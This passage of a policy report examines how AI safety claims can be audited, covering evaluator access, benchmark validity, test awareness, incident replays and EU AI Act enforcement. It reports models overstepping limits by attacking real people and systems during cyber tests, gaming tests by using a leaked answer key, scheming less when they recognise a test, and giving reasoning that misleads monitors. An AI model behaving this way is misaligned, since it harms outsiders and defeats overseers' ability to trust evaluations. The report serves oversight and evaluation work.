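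Other evaluators have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers, with only METR in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. SecureBio says that developers can't remove unfavourable findings from its reports, but Anthropic could still keep those findings unpublished by withholding approval for the whole report. AEF-1 calls for evaluators to state any limits on publication, so readers can check SecureBio's work on Claude for that statement.

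Redactions can matter even without a veto. In November METR published a separate study based on interviews with Anthropic staff and about 11 weeks of the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Readers therefore had less of the evidence they would need to check the conclusion.

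OpenAI announced four outside assessors the same month: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the terms differ widely. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. An assessor under such terms can still find real problems, but can't rule out others in the places it wasn't allowed to look. Its report should list what it asked for and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do.

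Closer access can also make auditors less independent. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, an article for *Scientific American*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people even more than to documents, but he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the embedded team and having colleagues outside the company check the team's conclusions would reduce the problem, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

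### Too few qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Demand is likely to rise, because six large companies have promised the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Few existing organisations are large enough to staff such a team.

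Strict rules on conflicts of interest worsen the shortage of qualified outsiders, as they would for a panel reviewing secret evidence. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting former employees work on one narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it. The lead auditor would hold no shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose theirs.

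Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, letting specialist firms work together under one lead auditor, and setting up an accreditation scheme. Evaluators would also need some legal protection, because a small nonprofit might otherwise avoid the riskiest models for fear of being sued over a finding made in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would limit that protection to evaluators who follow accepted practice.

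If the number of auditors grows quickly, the quality of their work could fall. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditing after Enron. It could give a second auditor the same access as the first, compare their conclusions and withdraw the accreditation of firms that do poor work. It would have to recruit from the same few hundred people, so it could probably repeat only a small sample of audits in its first years.

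## When a well-documented claim is still wrong

A safety claim can be false even if an auditor confirms every record behind it. The test may have measured something other than the risk, or the model may behave differently in use. The company may have changed the system since the test. Sometimes no test settles the question, and the conclusion rests on what the company's staff believe. Each of these failures shows up in a different part of the record.

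### Tests that measure something else

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its creators claimed.

| What the experts found | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines the thing it measures | 78.2% |
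| Experts would dispute the definition (among articles that have one) | 47.8% |
| The article gives evidence that the benchmark measures that thing | 53.4% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The article uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes articles that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. Disputed definitions are common in tests of alignment; Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. A company can report a harmlessness score accurately while its readers define harm differently.

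These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review doesn't cover companies' private tests of dangerous capabilities, which may be better or worse.

A test can also measure an extra skill by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, which some models have trouble producing. Suppose Larch worked out how to enter a server but typed the command in the wrong format. The attempt would be scored as a failure, and only the transcript would show that Larch had worked out how to get in. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting separately and allowing retries.

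A reader can look for this kind of failure by imagining a case in which the claim is false but the score stays the same, then checking whether any test item would detect it. If none would, the company should narrow the claim or add a test.

### Comparing attack success rates

Many safety claims are comparisons, such as "our new safeguards halved the success rate of attacks". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates often can't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate quantities worth comparing and are valid measurements of those quantities.

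One of their examples is a published contest between two ways of getting past the refusals of Llama 2, an open-weight model. One method had a success rate of 0.89 and the other 0.31. But the researchers had given the first method 392 responses to each harmful request and used the most promising one, while they had judged the second on a single response. If one response succeeds with probability *p*, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* responses is:

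1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a request works once in a hundred tries (*p* = 0.01), the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries (*k* = 392) is 0.98. The request would almost always count as a success under the first method and almost never under the second. The first method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

A company could mislead itself in the same way. Suppose each harmful request has a 2% chance of succeeding on any one try. If the company tried each request 100 times last year and ten times this year, the share of requests that succeed at least once would fall from 87% to 18%, even if the model hadn't changed. The record has to include the result of every try so that someone can recalculate both years' rates for the same number of tries.

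The requests may be a poor sample of harmful behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also looked at ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for the other seven. The study that introduced the prompts had reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time against two OpenAI models, so its invalid test exaggerated the danger. Grader error can also distort comparisons, even when the grader is equally accurate on both systems. In a constructed example, two systems that both have a true rate of 0.50 appear to score 0.60 and 0.46.

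### The Evaluation Differential

Reading the test items won't reveal whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of that difference for a particular behaviour:

ED = *P*(test) − *P*(deployment)

Here *P*(test) is how often the behaviour occurs under test-like conditions, and *P*(deployment) is how often it occurs on the same tasks under conditions that resemble ordinary use. The definition doesn't depend on why the two differ, so nobody has to decide whether the model is "aware" of anything.

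In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims a rate below 10% in deployment. Suppose other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, so that ED is −20. The deployment rate is then 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim is false even though the test rate was well below 10%.

Running the same test more times doesn't reveal whether a model behaves differently in deployment if only the average across conditions is reported. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour under test conditions and never in deployment, and the other shows it half the time in both. If an evaluator runs each model equally often under both conditions and averages the results, both models score 50%. A developer therefore has to record the conditions for each run and report the results for each condition separately.

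The effect on a safety claim depends on what kind of claim it is.

| Claim | Label | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can do this" | ED-stable | The claim, for the conditions tested |
| "The model does this in 5% of cases", with a known or suspected gap | ED-degraded | A rough range at best |
| "The model does this less than 10% of the time", with a gap big enough to cross the limit | ED-inverted | A statement about the test only |
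| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | ED-undetermined | A weakened claim, with a note of what evidence is missing |

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and the 20-point gap is hypothetical. Their evidence comes from incidents that developers had published. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its questions came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. In another, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Those figures don't measure whether the model behaved differently as a result.

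OpenAI and Apollo Research have come closest to measuring the gap between how models behave in tests and in ordinary use. They trained models to scheme less, and covert behaviour fell. When they then suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again, so part of the improvement seems to have depended on the models recognising that they were being tested. But a test with that reasoning suppressed still differs from ordinary use, so the rate of covert behaviour in deployment remains unknown.

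### TRACE and a registry of claims

The paper turns this idea into an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which works as follows:

1. Quote the claim, and state the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threshold and the model version.
2. Build a set of test-like conditions and a set of deployment-like ones. Ask people who don't know which is which to tell them apart, and list the cues that give the test away.
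3. Collect any evidence that the model recognises the test, from its behaviour, its statements and, if the developer allows it, its internal activity.
4. Replay the tasks under deployment-like conditions on the same version, then remove the cues one at a time to find out which ones matter.
5. Publish the original claim next to the version that the evidence still supports.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a registry in which every claim in a system card has its own identifier, linked to its scoring rule, test conditions, evidence and current status. Auditors could then revise one claim without rewriting the whole report. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* already numbers its claims. Claim 3.4, for instance, is that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. One limitation listed in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than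 Anthropic believes. If that proved true, a registry would let readers find every claim that depends on the assessment.

Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if the developer alone decides what counts as deployment-like, TRACE could become "compliance theatre" that approves whatever the developer already wanted to publish. They want outsiders to be able to challenge that decision. Sometimes there is no good choice, because the task exists only as a test. Larch's artificial break-ins might be such a case, and the claim about them would then stay undetermined.

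Developers have begun to publish how often models are aware of being tested, but they rarely estimate how this awareness affects the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that the card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much, and readers would need that information to correct the results.

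### The UK institute's replay

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in nine of the model's 43 runs. In its reasoning, the model had described its target as simulated.

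AISI had kept the transcripts, so its researchers could check whether a misunderstanding explained the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model offline from a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, stating or suggesting that the target was a real, uninvolved person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, including all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

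They also asked the model directly whether continuing would hurt a real person. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it went on attacking, so a test made up of such questions would have given it a reassuring and fully traceable score.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was.

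| Model | Runs in which it attempted an attack on an outsider | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Little: it considered that this might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 153 of 200 runs ended early at a length limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that results were fabricated |
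| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | As for Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | As for Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it stopped, it mainly cited practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less, but they also recognised the test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment. GPT-5.5's attack rate was zero, but the model might have attacked if doing so had been easier. The percentages alone don't show either problem.

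Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said this about a real person. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight. This cautious reading of ambiguous results suits claims on which a release depends.

A model's stated reasoning can also mislead a grader. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for believing the target was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 used them most. Anthropic had found that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A grader, human or automatic, should therefore compare what the model did with the task's limits before reading the model's explanation.

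The main results cover only cybersecurity exercises, and the researchers lacked information about how the companies had trained the models. But Mythos 5 also stood out in Anthropic's separate replay. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

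### When the system changes after the test

AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the result applies to the model without those safeguards. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and its September 1 card covers both. The two differ only in their safeguards, so a claim about how well the safeguards work must be tied to one model or the other.

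Changes that come later are harder to notice. In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. About a month after the launch, it tested a newer checkpoint with the same product name. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the newer checkpoint completed one simulated attack, "The Last Ones", in six out of ten attempts. It completed another, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three out of ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the version AISI tested first completed The Last Ones in three out of ten attempts, and that Anthropic's partners had also received the newer one.

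Anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated the model those partners were using. The rise from three to six may not mean much by itself. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. But a single success on Cooling Tower is enough to refute a claim that Mythos Preview can't complete it.

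This failure shows in the record as a mismatch between two identifiers or dates, provided the company has published both. A company should also say in advance which changes would suspend a claim. For Larch, these would be sensible triggers:

| Change | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| A new checkpoint under the same name | Suspend the claim for that version until it has taken the test |
| A new tool, new scaffold or larger computing budget | Rerun the test with the addition |
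| A weaker filter, or customers exempt from it | Retest the safeguards; the capability score still stands |
| A better way of drawing out the model's abilities | Repeat the elicitation, even though the product is the same |
| An incident that contradicts the claim | Withdraw the claim while investigating |

Readers can easily overlook how much computing power a model uses per answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews model reports, notes in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5-Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power per answer. OpenAI tests it separately only where it thinks the extra power matters. That saves effort, but readers need the reason for each omitted test, since more computing power can raise scores on the tasks that a threshold covers.

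A company also needs to give its claim an expiry date, because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model that hasn't changed. It could base the date on how far the model is from the threshold and how fast scores are rising. Suppose the upper end of the margin of error for Larch's score is 44%, the threshold is 50%, and better methods have been raising scores on similar tasks by three percentage points a month. The claim should then expire after (50 − 44) / 3 = 2 months. The monthly figure would be a rough estimate, but publishing it would let others argue for a different one.

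### When the conclusion rests on judgement

A test that a model passes easily can no longer show that the model lacks a capability. Anthropic faced this problem by February 2026, when it published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so they no longer helped to rule out the next threshold. METR noted that Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on its survey of 16 employees.

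The card also gave estimates of how much the model raised productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. People whose estimates differ that much may be doing different work or defining productivity differently, and an average would hide this.

Small surveys are also imprecise. If all 16 employees had clearly said the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, and had been a random sample of staff, up to 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed (at 95% confidence). And a majority of staff can be wrong about a model they have used for only a few weeks.

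Later reports haven't solved the problem. In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of the July card, Mowshowitz complains that the autonomy tests are still fully saturated and that Anthropic is relying on impressions. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic cites internal measures that show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. This is better evidence than a survey if readers can see how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from other factors. On novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of the weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold.

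Comparing a new model with the previous one is reasonable for one release but risky over several. If each of five models scores three points higher than the one before, every report can truthfully call the increase modest, even though the total increase is 15 points. Companies should also compare each new model with a fixed earlier one for which they have strong evidence.

An expert judgement can still be traceable if the company records:

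- the exact question, with a date by which the answer will be known;
- who answered, how the company chose them, and whether they worked on the model or own shares in the company;
- each person's probability before any discussion;
- what evidence each person used and what would change their mind;
- who turned the answers into a decision, and by what rule;
- what actually happened.

Probabilities make it possible to check forecasters later. A common method gives each forecast a penalty equal to the square of its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two employees put the chance that a model could replace a junior researcher within three months at 5% and 40%, and it turns out that it could. Their penalties are 0.90 and 0.36. In Anthropic's survey, both would have chosen "<50% chance", so nobody could have learned whose forecast was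 better.

The company should also give the same evidence and question to a few outsiders who haven't seen the staff's answers. Even if they agree with the staff, the published claim should call the conclusion a judgement, since it still isn't a test result. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it holds its view on novel weapons "with some uncertainty", but readers would have a better idea of how much if it gave a probability.

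### Paperwork and corrections

Documentation requirements can take time a safety team could spend making the model safer, and they don't make a company careful. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to culture. His view carries weight because he wrote the kind of document that disclosure rules require. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that people determined to get around rules will always manage to, so rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture.

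Defenders of documentation can reply that people can find and correct an error only if there is a record of it. After publishing its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its checks and found 11 BrowseComp problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. It reran them with the leaked answers removed, and the model got eight right. Anthropic lowered the published score from 86.81% to 86.57% and listed the change. The correction is tiny, but it was possible only because the company had kept the individual answers. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

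Stored records can also help investigate more serious incidents. When Anthropic learned that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it searched its old transcripts for other cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is useful evidence, but the large number of transcripts makes it look stronger than it is. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Claude may also share the blind spots of the models it was checking.

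Corrections don't always change what a company does. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, and released the model. That may have been the right decision, but a reader can't tell from the new rating what level of risk would have stopped the release. The objection about paperwork applies most strongly to records that can't affect a decision, so a company short of time should first drop unused fields and keep the transcripts, the thresholds and the grounds for withdrawal. A regulator could test whether the remaining records affect decisions by asking which claims the company has weakened or withdrawn since its last report, and what it changed in the product as a result.

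## European Union duties and their enforcement

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how much of the evidence behind a safety claim to document. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a highly capable model on the EU market to document some of it. Most of the evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the public sees much less.

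### What the Act requires

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the market a *provider*. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

*Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, applies to all general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation of the model's testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on it. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from both duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

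Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises the four duties that Article 55 adds for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, monitor and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires their documentation to include a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results.

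These two articles require a provider to publish only one document, a summary of its training data, so a provider could comply with both without publishing any safety claims.

### The Model Report

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The chapter's full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

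Companies that sign the chapter first write a framework that divides each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. They also add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But the companies choose the tiers and the margin themselves.

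Under Commitment 7, companies then send the AI Office a Model Report for each model. Measure 7.2 covers the reasoning that outsiders most often can't find. The company has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. But it can write all this after seeing the results, so the measure doesn't replace a decision rule registered before the test.

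Under Measure 7.3, the company reports all test results relevant to the risks, along with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and must supply more if the AI Office asks.

Five samples are likely to reveal a common problem but miss a rare one. Larch refused in 130 of its 400 attempts, so five random transcripts would have an 86% chance of including a refusal. If a grader had misjudged 2% of the answers in a large test, five samples would have only a 10% chance of including a mistake. The AI Office would need about 150 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

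The company must send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. Until then, it provides an interim version with its reasons for release and any wider changes in risk, but not the test results. The AI Office could therefore have a safety claim about a model already on the market for three weeks before it receives the evidence to check that claim.

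Companies must update the report if something undermines their justification, such as a serious incident, a new tool or a better way of testing. If they change a model deliberately, they must finish updating the report before releasing the change. They also send an update for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update has a version number, a date and a list of changes, so the AI Office can tell which claim applied when.

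### What counts as a good evaluation

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting, and external validity means they are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

The glossary gives examples of how to demonstrate each one. A company can show internal validity by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and reporting how often human graders agree. It can show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. It can show reproducibility by giving the AI Office its data, code and elicitation methods through a secure channel, so even a test too dangerous to publish can meet the standard.

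The requirements on elicitation are more specific. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the company's own risk scenario, and must use tools and scaffolding equivalent to those the company expects in real use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming on tests. Larch's original test would not meet these requirements, because the testers used a plain prompt and left the model's refusals on.

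Evaluators also need enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. OpenAI has signed the Code, but SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. This doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example, but the AI Office could reasonably ask OpenAI why four were enough.

### When a company needs outside evaluators

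Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each model, in addition to their own staff. There are two exceptions.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must have no other reason to think it more dangerous. The reference model must either have gone on the market before July 2025 or completed the chapter's full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model well.

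Neither route requires an outsider to have tested the reference model, so several small increases in a row could take a company's models well beyond any that outsiders have examined. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a comparison with the last externally tested model.

The other exception is for a company that looks early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and doesn't find one. It can go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies may need this exception often because qualified evaluators are scarce.

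After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic reportedly has to approve SecureBio's reports before publication. If this measure covered SecureBio's access, an approval right with no time limit would be hard to reconcile with it.

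### What the public gets to see

Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and show them to the AI Office on request. They also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. The chapter doesn't explicitly require companies to keep every transcript, although a company that deleted them couldn't supply further random samples.

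Publication is much more limited. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

| Link of the trace | What the AI Office sees | What the public must be able to see |
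|---|---|---|
| Decision | How the company decided, and whether outsiders influenced it | Nothing specific |
| Claim | The full justification, and what would overturn it | A high-level description of the results of the risk assessment |
| Threshold | The risk tiers, the safety margin and the reasons for them | A summary of the framework |
| Score | All relevant results | At most a high-level description |
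| Grading | How the company scored the tests | Nothing specific |
| Raw outputs | Five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | Nothing |
| Test items | A description of the tests and tasks | Nothing specific |
| Elicitation | The methods, and the resources the testers had | Nothing specific |
| Checkpoint | A description of the versions on the market, and a comparison of their scores | Nothing specific |

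Even the AI Office may have trouble confirming which model version was used in each test, because the chapter doesn't call for a hash or dated identifier of that version. A buyer with only the public summary would have to rely on whatever else the company chooses to publish.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this chapter is optional for companies that neither make nor plan a model with systemic risk, so it binds fewer companies than the Commission lists.

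Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list of signatories either.

A company that stays out must still comply with the Act and use other adequate means to show the Commission that it does. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The Act doesn't say what form this evidence should take. A company could start by going through the chapter measure by measure and explaining what it does instead.

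### Enforcement step by step

Until August 2, 2026, the Commission couldn't compel a company to open its models. In May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without securing access, while OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now take the following steps, though it doesn't have to use them all:

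1. The AI Office discusses its concerns with the company. The European Commission calls these technical dialogues its "first tool of choice".
2. It sends a binding request for documents or information.
3. It evaluates the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
4. The Commission requires the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
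5. It opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.
6. It sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply.
7. It closes the case or imposes a fine, which the company can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, contains the detailed rules. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. With this access, the Commission can check the checkpoint link directly by comparing the tested version with the one that customers use.

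The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, where it needs this to protect the evaluation. Without those logs, the company can't see the test questions, so it can't train its next model on them. The Commission then has to keep a full record itself, because there will be no company logs to consult in a later dispute about what happened.

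The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before doing so, it must consider whether they share ownership, management or staff with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence comes into serious doubt.

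In urgent cases, the Commission can order *interim measures* before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access, but *Article 101*, on the European Commission's website, sets the same 3% maximum in those cases.

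That limit also applies to supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the AI Office doubts a statement in a Model Report, it can formally request the supporting evidence, and the company risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years.

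Outsiders can prompt an investigation too. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, for example if the model doesn't match its documentation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But the regulation protects business secrets throughout, so the public may never see the records used to decide a case.

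### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission began using these powers within a month. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, while others went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

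It then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models broke out of cybersecurity tests into real systems. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the first incidents before making them public. But by November the Commission still lacked a full account of the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On November 6 the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

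OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December but may wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

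The companies' best legal defence may be that the Act doesn't cover research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this view, the Act doesn't apply to a model that attacks somebody during a pre-release test, however badly its developer ran the test.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents may show a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument fits Article 55, which KultureGeek notes also covers risks from developing a model.

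The exemption is weaker for a model that was already on sale when the test took place. A company also can't easily avoid the Act by keeping a powerful model for its own use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but that exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Investigators will therefore need to know which checkpoint was used in each test, when the test took place, and whether customers or employees were already using that checkpoint.

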